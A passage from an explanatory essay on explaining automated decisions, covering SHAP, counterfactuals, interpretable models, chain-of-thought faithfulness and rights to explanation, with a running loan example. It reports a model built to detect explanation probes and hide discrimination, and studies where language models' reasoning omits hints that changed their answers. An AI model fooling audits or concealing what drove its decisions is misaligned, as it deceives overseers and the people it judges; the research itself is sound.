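Günther and colleagues proved that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative even if the model could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it covers only records along a line, and a randomly chosen applicant has zero probability of falling on that line.

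The sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, an applicant with no savings should save 100 Deutschmarks, but this works only as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Few people would guess that condition. The card also indicates that her housing makes no difference, but that changing jobs might.

A card for Ana would reveal a weakness of nearest counterfactuals. With savings of 14 she would score exactly 560, so if her income slipped from 30 to 29, the lender would refuse her at 558. This counterfactual has no range of approved records around it and is therefore not stable. Savings of 16 would give her 570 points and leave room for her income to fall to 25. The card could say:

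> The lender would have approved your loan if you had had savings of at least €16,000. This holds as long as your income is at least €25,000 and you have no further late payments. Any refused applicant with a score of 490 or more would be approved with the same increase in savings.

SHAP needs a more technical card. In the paper's example, a doctor sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and that older patients have higher values. The doctor may infer that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But in one model with this pattern, the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the age. This is possible because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. That can't happen in additive models, where each feature contributes separately. The card therefore shows,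 for the 50 most similar patients, how much the prediction changes when age varies. If the results differ widely, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP values as the effect of age.

The cards depend on the provider calculating the stable ranges honestly. Calculating them is easy for a decision tree, whose questions divide the records into boxes, but harder for other models. Günther and colleagues have not tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings among real applicants or doctors. A provider could also issue a correct card for a range too narrow to be useful, although the applicant would be able to see that.

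### Conflicting and manipulated explanations

Long before these proposals, researchers had noticed that explanation methods often contradict each other. Even for the lender's formula, a method that measures how fast the score changes would rank savings (5 points per thousand euros) above income (2 points), while SHAP gives each −20. Krishna and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem" in 2022 and found that practitioners often resolved such disagreements by rule of thumb.

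Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each method measures, as with the late payment that ranks first but doesn't reverse the decision. The remaining disagreement is more worrying because the results can depend on settings such as the reference group, and a lender with something to hide could choose the settings that suit it.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a provider could go further and build a model to deceive the explanation method. Both SHAP and LIME, an older method that fits a simple formula to the outputs around one case, test a model on artificial mixtures of records. The deceptive model detected these mixtures and discriminated only on genuine records, so the explanations named harmless features. A year later, the group showed that counterfactuals could be manipulated too.

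Researchers have since developed versions of SHAP that use more realistic records, and counterfactuals that are more likely to stay valid after small changes. But manipulation has also advanced. Günther and colleagues cite work from 2024 on developing models that always come with harmless explanations, and a proof from the same year that auditing explanations afterwards is hard. Their own theorems apply even when everybody is honest. Bordt and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that post hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal settings.

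### Models that people can read

Rudin went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that organisations should give up post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, because they can be "misleading and often wrong", and use models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or points-based scores. If a post hoc explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it will be wrong about some people, who have no way of knowing it.

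The usual reply is that complex models predict better. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they noted that such models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. An explanation method that works with any model lets an organisation keep that accuracy. But Lundberg and Lee also wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

Rudin disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data is a table of meaningful features such as income and savings. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and one of them may be readable. Suzuki's proof does not show whether lending is complex enough for readability to reduce accuracy.

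A lender can measure how much accuracy it loses by using a readable model instead of a complex one. It trains both models on some of its past loans and compares them on the rest. Suppose each model approves 10,000 of the remaining loans, and 300 of those approved by the readable model defaulted, compared with 290 of those approved by the complex one. Using the readable model would then mean ten more defaults, and the lender can calculate their cost in euros. This is an estimate, because the lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

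Rudin's case seems strong for credit decisions that use about a dozen features, and a lender should have to show a real gain in accuracy before relying on post hoc explanations. The case is weaker for images, where a pixel means nothing by itself.

Readability also has limits. If many models are equally accurate, Ana might get a loan under one readable formula but not under another, and reading either formula wouldn't show why the lender chose it. A readable model also helps only if the lender lets people see it. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP values can be uninformative even for additive models, if each feature's contribution can jump up and down without limit. Someone who could see those contributions plotted as curves wouldn't have this problem.

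### Testing a causal explanation

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) observes that a requirement offers little protection if nobody can check it. Causal explanations are easier to check because they imply predictions about what the model will do with other inputs.

The main test is to give people the explanation and some altered records, ask them to predict the outputs, and then run those records through the model. For Ana's lender, the records might include these:

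| Altered record | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income 50 | 540 | refusal |
| Income 50, address outside district D | 570 | approval |
| Savings 6, no late payment | 560 | approval |
| Savings 20, two late payments | 550 | refusal |

A second group should make the same predictions knowing only that the lender refused Ana. If they do as well as the first group, the explanation added nothing. The tester should also have an expert apply the explanation mechanically. If the expert's predictions are wrong, the explanation is unfaithful or leaves out something important. If the expert predicts correctly but ordinary readers do not, the explanation may be accurate but hard to understand.

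Some of the altered records should differ from the original in several features at once, because changing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. All of them should look like genuine applications and go through the live system, because a model like the one Slack and colleagues built would behave well on obvious test cases.

Another test is for stability. The tester first decides how much the explanation may vary, then makes small changes to Ana's record, such as setting her income to 29 or 31, and asks for a new explanation each time. With the lender's formula, the late payment gets −30 every time. But in one of the models in the explanation card paper, similar patients of almost the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. A stable explanation isn't necessarily correct, since a program that gave late payments as the reason for every refusal would also be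 stable.

The tester can also run the explanation software on models whose workings are known. Given the lender's formula and applicants with the averages above, SHAP software should return −20, −20, −30 and −24. If it returns 0 for the address, somebody has probably restricted the reference group to district D. If the tester adds the unused phone prefix and the software gives it −12, the software is using conditional averages. The tester can also check that the software gives −30 for the late payment in Model B. Removing that late payment restores 60 points, so an applicant's SHAP values need not equal the points they would get back.

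## Checking the reasons a language model gives

Programs that calculate SHAP values or search for counterfactuals examine a model from outside. Asking a large language model for its reasons seems easier, because anyone can do it and the model answers in fluent sentences. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse". The model refuses Ana's application. When a loan officer asks why, it writes, "The applicant has low savings and a recent late payment, which together indicate a high risk of default."

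The reason the model gave may be what caused the refusal. But language models learn from text that includes many explanations of why banks refuse loans, so this one could have written the same sentence even if Ana's address had made the difference. To find out whether the explanation is correct in the causal sense, someone has to check it against what the model does.

A fluent justification proves little, because language models will justify almost any decision, including ones they did not make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models short cases that already included a decision, such as a refused loan, and asked them to justify it. Each model then had to justify the opposite decision in the same case. Apart from four technical failures, the models justified both decisions.

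### Three places to look for reasons

The officer's question produced a self-explanation, which the model writes on request after its answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because a language model chooses each word based partly on the words before it, this reasoning can affect the answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. The model's internal computation, the numbers that pass through the network's layers for every word, certainly produces all of this text, but nobody can read those numbers without special tools.

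Written reasoning doesn't always affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier test in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), cites a study of models that settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding. Even reasoning that the model needs can be incomplete, because the model can also use parts of the application that it never mentions.

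### A hint experiment, step by step

Researchers seldom know the cause of a model's answer, so they often introduce one themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested six kinds of hint on two newer models. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

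Young repeated the experiment with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One trial runs as follows.

1. The researcher asks the plain question. Suppose the model answers C.
2. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong.
3. If the model still answers C, or switches to D, the trial doesn't count. If it switches to B, the hint has probably changed the answer.
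4. The researcher reads the reasoning. If it relies openly on the professor, it is faithful in this respect. If it argues for B from the subject matter alone, it leaves out what changed the answer.

Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 trials. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged these hints. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgment and passed the remaining cases to three judging models.

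| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor suggests that the reasoning usually mentioned him but often gave a different basis for the answer. The overall rate according to the single judge was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria were broader. The rate therefore depends heavily on the hints and the marking, so a lender can't quote it as a general property of its model.

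Young's comparison of the reasoning texts with the final answers matters more for someone in Ana's position. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Companies often show customers only the final answer, so an auditor who can read the stored reasoning may learn of an influence that the customer never sees.

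Hint experiments also have limits. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an answer may change by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should not treat single runs as definitive evidence. As models improve, fewer of them follow planted hints, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, may still be influenced by a cue the researchers didn't test.

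### Factors that loan decisions leave out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for factors that influence models' decisions about loans, jobs and university places but usually go unmentioned in their reasoning. For the loans, the researchers used 2,500 invented applications and seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model read a few of the applications and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers created two versions of an application that differed only in that factor, and compared the decisions. They reported a factor as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

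All seven models had at least one such factor in their loan decisions. Five approved women more often than men, by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.8 points higher when the text suggested good English. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions by 3.7 points. In one pair of applications that differed only in the applicant's religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Its reasoning didn't mention religion in either version.

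These effects are averages. A 3.7-point difference means that religion made no difference to most applicants, and finding out whether it affected a particular one requires testing that person's application. The edits may also have changed more than intended, although the researchers had a language model screen them and discarded 42% of the candidate factors. To check the method, they instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the method found 85% of them. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the procedure is more useful to a lender than the individual percentages.

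### Predicting the answers to altered questions

A self-explanation, like any causal explanation, should help a reader predict the model's other outputs. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation misled the reader, even though both answers are correct. Chen and colleagues found that the explanations models gave in their tests often led to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions.

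Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging results with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answers for similar cases that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

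(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. They did worst on moral dilemmas, with an average of 6%, and best on diabetes, with 42.8%. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, because nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. For one model that scored 35.6%, the researchers estimated that the score would have been only 77.8% even if the predictors had known its most likely answer to every question.

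In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could go straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. An applicant who relied on an explanation like this would learn a rule that the model doesn't follow.

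The predictors in this study were language models, and the same explanations may help people more or less. Hong and Roth included human readers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and Mayne and colleagues report that those results were also positive. The test works best for decisions with few possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that no explanation could let a reader predict the exact wording of a model's summary. A tester would have to ask the reader to predict something narrower, such as whether the summary will mention the late payment.

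Researchers disagree on whether models have information about their own decisions that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that self-explanations contain a little of this information. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models on the same data about one of them, and both learned to predict that model's behaviour equally well. The dispute matters little for a lender, because even the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found is small.

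Karvonen and colleagues also show how to find a cause without asking the model for one. Google's Gemma 3 27B kept misstating the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. The code had two settings named "max" and "min" that didn't work as a maximum and minimum. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs with these names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b", so the misleading names were a cause of the error. An AI agent carried out thousands of such investigations, each of which cost roughly $1 to $2 and included 5 to 15 experiments in the full version.

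### Looking at the internal computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of the calculations inside it. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network whose components together produce a particular behaviour.

Causal abstraction, which compares the model with a simpler algorithm, is one way to test this kind of explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks the lender's language model first works out whether an applicant has ever paid late and then uses the result in its decision. She runs the model on Ana's application and on Ben's, who has always paid on time. She then copies the internal numbers that supposedly represent "never paid late" from Ben's run into Ana's. If she is right, the model should now give the same decision as the simple algorithm would if Ana had never paid late. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share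 of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm give the same decision.

Circuit tracing starts from a particular prompt instead of a proposed algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and mapped which of its features influenced which others as it produced an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was correct, but the model had not used that method. The researchers acknowledge that circuit tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

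A circuit that explains most loan decisions may not explain Ana's. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model can handle different examples of the same task by different mechanisms. Tools that read the model's internal numbers may not help predict its decisions either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three such tools and asked it whether certain changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. This result doesn't count against circuit tracing, which they did not test.

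### Several explanations for one network

More than one internal explanation can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers wanted to know whether the usual tests could show which method the network used.

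The tests could not single out one explanation of how the network computed XOR. The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values. Both passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways in total to match the algorithms to parts of the network. Larger networks had more explanations, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

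Causal abstraction needs a map that translates the network's internal numbers into the steps of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, complicated maps even matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The map was presumably performing the computation that the researchers meant to find in the network.

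The usual remedy is to allow only simple, linear maps, which came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained. But this assumes that networks store information in a linear form, and there is evidence that they don't always do that. Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, though their experiments show that learning one is sometimes possible.

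Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. One is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Another is that their networks were tiny and large ones may behave differently. However, the researchers also found thousands of valid circuits in the final layers of a somewhat larger network that recognised handwritten digits. A third reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

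The last reply seems right for Ana. If two internal explanations make the same predictions about altered applications, she can use either. The reply is less satisfactory for a regulator who wants to know whether the model infers applicants' ethnicity internally, because the two explanations might differ on whether it does.

### Equal explanations for equal decisions

A lender could treat two applicants alike but explain its decision more fully to one of them. In May 2026, Veldanda set out to measure this kind of difference using 80 cases from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each case had two versions with the same decision. They differed only in a sign, often a name, of the person's gender, race, age, religion or a combination of these. Five models wrote justifications for the decisions.

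The paper reports significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. This result is weaker than it looks because it uses the size of the difference within each pair, regardless of who got the longer or friendlier text. Two texts almost always differ a little, so these differences would be above zero even if the models favoured nobody. A better comparison would include how much the justifications vary when only an irrelevant detail changes.

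The results that show which group got more are more informative. Women got justifications that averaged 17 words longer than men's and contained more distinct reasons. People presented as Muslim got about 1.5 fewer reasons than those presented as Christian, but this figure comes from only eight cases, each given to five models. Differences by race were small and not statistically significant. Veldanda had no human readers rate the texts, so it is unclear whether the longer ones were more useful.

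The two justifications in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Telling models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. A lender can avoid most of these differences by using a form with the same fields for every refusal letter.

### What to tell someone the model refused

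The lender shouldn't present the model's self-explanation to Ana as the reason for her refusal. It can treat the explanation as a list of possible reasons and test each one on her application, along with factors the explanation leaves out. For example, it could run several versions of the application 30 times each, with the same model and settings that produced the refusal.

| Version of Ana's application | Refusals in 30 runs |
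|---|---|
| As submitted | 27 |
| No late payment | 25 |
| Savings of 14 instead of 2 | 24 |
| Address outside district D | 6 |

The explanation that the model gave the loan officer named her savings and the late payment, but changing either one makes little difference. The address, which it didn't mention, makes a large one. (The lender should also change both of the named factors together, since they may interact.) An honest letter could say:

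> An AI system assessed your application. In repeated tests, it refused your application 27 times out of 30. When we changed only your address to one outside district D, it refused 6 times out of 30. Removing the late payment from your record made little difference.

This letter describes how the system behaves, not what it "thought". It also shows that the system would sometimes have approved the same application, so the refusal was partly due to chance. A lender may be reluctant to send such a letter, but it could not truthfully blame the late payment instead. The lender should keep the exact prompt and model version, which an auditor needs for a rerun, along with any written reasoning.

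A different design would avoid much of this work. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The lender could likewise use the language model only to read Ana's documents and fill in her income, savings and late payments, and use the old formula to make the decision. The table of points would then be a faithful explanation of the score. The model could still misread a bank statement and record two late payments instead of one, but Ana could see that mistake in the table.

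## Telling people enough to make their own choices

Suppose Ana's lender sends her the table of points. She can see what lowered her score, but she may not know whether she could qualify within a year or should give up on the loan. Under the autonomy meaning, the lender has explained its system only when Ana knows enough to pursue her own goals. The information therefore has to reach her early enough to use and cover options available to her.

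### Why people are owed this information

Vaassen's definition of transparency, on which a person must be in a position to grasp the causal explanations of a system's outcomes, is the starting point of an argument about autonomy. The rest of Vaassen's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To grasp a causal explanation is to know how changes in the causes would change the outcome.
2. If a system is opaque to someone, she therefore doesn't know how to influence its decisions.
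3. People direct their lives partly by preparing for important decisions, for example by choosing a degree that employers want.
4. They cannot prepare if they don't know what counts.
5. The ability to direct one's own life matters morally.

Opacity in life-changing decisions is therefore a moral problem even when the decisions are accurate and fair. Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs better than any person or rival program could. Applicants can demand a second assessment without AI, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or go on an exchange. She may give up her role in the student union for an extra maths credit that does nothing for her application,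 and a right of appeal comes too late to help her with that choice.

The fourth step is open to doubt, because people often prepare quite well by guessing. But guessing works worst with systems that find patterns nobody expected, and finding such patterns is a common reason for using machine learning. Vaassen doesn't ask for every pattern to be disclosed. Applicants should learn that GOV-1 almost always requires a degree, but not that a Twitter handle without numerals adds 0.02% to the chances of one narrow group. Disclosure also has drawbacks. If word got out that GOV-1 favoured members of debate clubs, students would join for that reason alone, and membership would be a weaker sign of their skills.

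Other considerations can outweigh Vaassen's reason for disclosure. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for a right, so that disclosure is not left to the decision-maker's discretion. On the paper's account of rights, a constraint on decision-makers must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

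People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected. This interest is important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. For instance, punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to obey the law.

To meet the second condition, Vredenburgh has to show that people need explanations and not just evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would have needed to know the rule and the reasons for it to understand the same evidence.

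The third condition is harder to meet. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, a detailed one too difficult to understand, and one tailored to each person too expensive. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, the reasons for them, and general facts about what helps people satisfy the rules. Experts would then help people apply this information to their own cases, free of charge. Welfare caseworkers already do something similar. After Indiana automated its eligibility checks, people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

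Critics doubt that self-advocacy can support such a right. Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are true and can be checked, and that requiring such explanations makes decisions worse whenever the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way. They accept that legality, fairness or trust may still call for an explanation. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that people have no such right in most cases. Cordasco and Véliz's objection has some force for a decision like choosing a research director, but little in Ana's case, because her lender fixed its criteria before she applied.

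In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham start from respect for people as agents. They argue that respecting someone's autonomy requires not denying her what she needs to bring her own values into the important parts of her life. She needs information to act effectively and to understand her situation, which they call practical and cognitive agency. She therefore has a claim to both kinds of information, although other considerations can defeat it.

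The claim based on practical agency holds when a system has restricted what a person can do, the effects on her life are serious, and information about the system would help her act and correct or reduce those effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is supposed to judge things she is responsible for. The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job after a background check confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. She then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. Knowing how the companies copy one another's data would give her a better chance of stopping the error from coming back.

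Carmen Arroyo wanted her son to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk or speak. The landlord turned him away because screening software reported a disqualifying criminal record, without giving any details. He had never been convicted of a crime. Arroyo learned the reason too late to act on it, but Rubel and colleagues think she was still entitled to it so that she could judge for herself what had happened. She needed little technical detail for this, mainly the fact that an automated system had done the check and had not considered her son's condition.

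Vaassen and Vredenburgh mostly value information for what a person can do with it, so their accounts are less useful in a case like Arroyo's. Suppose Ana wanted the loan for a flat that somebody else has since bought. No advice will get her the flat, but she could still reasonably want to know that her address lowered her score by 30 points.

In *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, Hill replies that rival moral theories, such as consequentialism, can accept Rubel and colleagues' diagnoses without accepting their claims about autonomy. If so, a lender can accept the practical demands without first deciding which moral theory is correct.

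### Human judges and old medicines

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. We accept decisions from judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. A hiring committee may say only that a candidate's references were unconvincing, so a similar summary from a machine should be enough.

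This is a good objection to demands for a full account of a network's internal workings. It barely weakens the arguments from autonomy, because they apply to human decision-makers too. A student is no better off if a secretive committee replaces GOV-1. Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which human officials have a man executed without ever telling him the charge. Vaassen adds that a committee's own summary can be the wrong explanation. If its members unconsciously mark down foreign-sounding names, applicants need to know about that pattern, even though no member would give it as a reason.

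The reply that the social setting explains human decisions but not an AI system's is only partly convincing. A patient may know how hospitals usually work and still not know why her doctor chose a particular treatment. Vredenburgh makes the more practical point that it is often easier to explain an algorithm's decisions than a person's. The lender can rerun Ana's application through the algorithm with higher savings as often as it likes, which it can't do with a loan officer's judgement.

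London (2019) raises a related objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium works. Hospitals that chose an explainable diagnostic tool over a more accurate one would miss diseases they could have found.

A patient can know what to expect from a treatment without knowing how it works. If she knows that aspirin usually relieves a headache and can cause stomach bleeding, she can decide whether to take it. London's examples therefore count against requiring an explanation of how a treatment works, but not against the autonomy meaning, which requires reliable information about what will happen.

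Accuracy figures don't always provide that information. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals had given them especially intensive treatment. A doctor who relied on a prediction of low risk to send asthmatic patients home would have put them in danger, however well the model fitted past cases. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models expressed the pattern as a readable rule. London could fairly reply that a trial measuring what happened to patients would also have revealed the problem, but the trial might have harmed some of them first.

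### What a patient must be told

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before treating her. In *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023) distinguish four levels of information that a doctor might give a patient about AI, such as a program that has found signs of cancer on a lung X-ray.

| Level | Question | What the doctor might say |
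|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Was an AI system used? | "A program helped me read your X-ray." |
| Intelligibility | How do such systems generally work? | "It learned from X-rays that specialists had labelled, so it can repeat their mistakes." |
| Interpretability | How does this system work? | "It looks for 15 diseases, and we know less about how well it does for people under 40." |
| Explainability | Why did it give this result? | "It reacted to this shadow in the left lung." |

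Ursin and colleagues consider only disclosure obligatory in every case. Beyond that, the doctor should ask how much the patient wants to know, and volunteer more if the treatment that may follow is invasive, irreversible or likely to reduce the patient's quality of life. A finding of lung cancer can lead to surgery or chemotherapy, so it calls for the highest level. Disclosure is enough for a program that estimates someone's age from an X-ray.

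According to Ursin (2021), a white paper written on behalf of France's radiologists sets a stricter rule: doctors must not use an algorithm, even for a second opinion, if they can't explain its result to the patient. This would stop doctors from using an excellent cancer detector whose results they can't explain, even for patients who would gladly accept it without an explanation.

All four levels concern the software, whereas the patient mostly has to decide about treatment. She might understand exactly which shadow the program reacted to and still not know that a biopsy could confirm the finding before surgery. German law, which Ursin and colleagues take as their starting point, fills this gap by requiring doctors to explain a procedure's expected consequences, its risks and the alternatives. A patient who faces surgery after such an X-ray should therefore learn at least:

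- that a program contributed to the finding, and that a doctor is responsible for the diagnosis;
- how often the program is wrong for patients like her, or that nobody knows;
- what a further test could settle, and what she would risk by waiting for it;
- which treatments she could choose, including none, and how each would probably affect her life.

She needs this information whether or not explicability is a principle of its own. Ursin argued in 2021 that the four older principles of bioethics already cover it.

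### Finding Ana a route to the loan

In lending, recourse means the steps an applicant can take to get a better decision next time. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) presents a method for finding these steps when a model adds up weighted features. The user specifies which features a person can change and in which direction, which rules out impossible changes such as lowering one's age. The method then lists combinations of changes that would lead to approval, or establishes that there are none. A lender can run it on all its applicants to see whether the model leaves some of them with no way to qualify.

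The single-change counterfactuals gave Ana two routes, doubling her income to 60 or raising her savings from 2 to 14. Now suppose she finds a job that pays 10 more and saves 8 of it. Her income is then 40 and her savings are 10:

500 + 2 × 40 + 5 × 10 − 40 − 30 = 560

She gets the loan with a third of the pay rise required by the first route and two thirds of the savings required by the second. Neither change would be enough alone, because this smaller pay rise would bring her to 520 and the smaller savings to 540.

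A search that allows several changes at once can still pass over this route. If it measures changes by the typical differences between applicants (15 for income and 4 for savings), doubling Ana's income counts as 2 units. The combined route comes to 10/15 + 8/4, or about 2.7 units. The search ranks it as harder because it counts the savings as a separate effort, even though they come out of Ana's raise.

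To solve this problem, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* for finding the easiest actions that would lead to approval, taking their effects into account, instead of the nearest approved record. In their example, a bank adds a customer's salary to five times her account balance and requires a total of $225,000. A customer with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 could qualify with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if 30% of any raise ends up in her account, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because her balance rises to $28,000.

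To find such routes, the lender needs facts that its formula doesn't contain. If Ana's raise is 10 before tax, she may take home only 6 or 7 and need more than a year to save 8. If the new job requires a car, she may save nothing. Vaassen, drawing on Rudin, notes that the smallest change depends on a person's circumstances, since one family may find it easier to earn more than to move and another may not. It is therefore better to offer several routes and let Ana choose. Suppose the lender ignores late payments after three years:

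| Route | Income | Savings | Other change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pay rise | 60 | 2 | – | 560 |
| Saving only | 30 | 14 | – | 560 |
| Smaller pay rise, mostly saved | 40 | 10 | – | 560 |
| Waiting and saving | 30 | 6 | late payment expires | 560 |
| Moving and saving | 30 | 8 | address outside district D | 560 |

All five routes only just reach the threshold, so Ana should aim a little higher.

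The lender may not want to tell Ana that moving could get her approved. Moving probably wouldn't make her any more likely to repay, and if many applicants moved, the lender would approve more loans without getting safer borrowers. Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to tell people what generally causes good outcomes such as repayment, partly to discourage this kind of gaming. But Ana also needs to know the rules the lender actually applies. If the lender is embarrassed to tell people to move, it should stop scoring addresses rather than hide that it does.

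### The doctor or official who uses the system

A loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" on a screen has no good basis for following the recommendation or overriding it, so the officer's autonomy is at stake as well as Ana's. Doctors are in the same position, which is why Ursin and colleagues want them to have access to the reasons for a program's output even when the patient doesn't ask for them.

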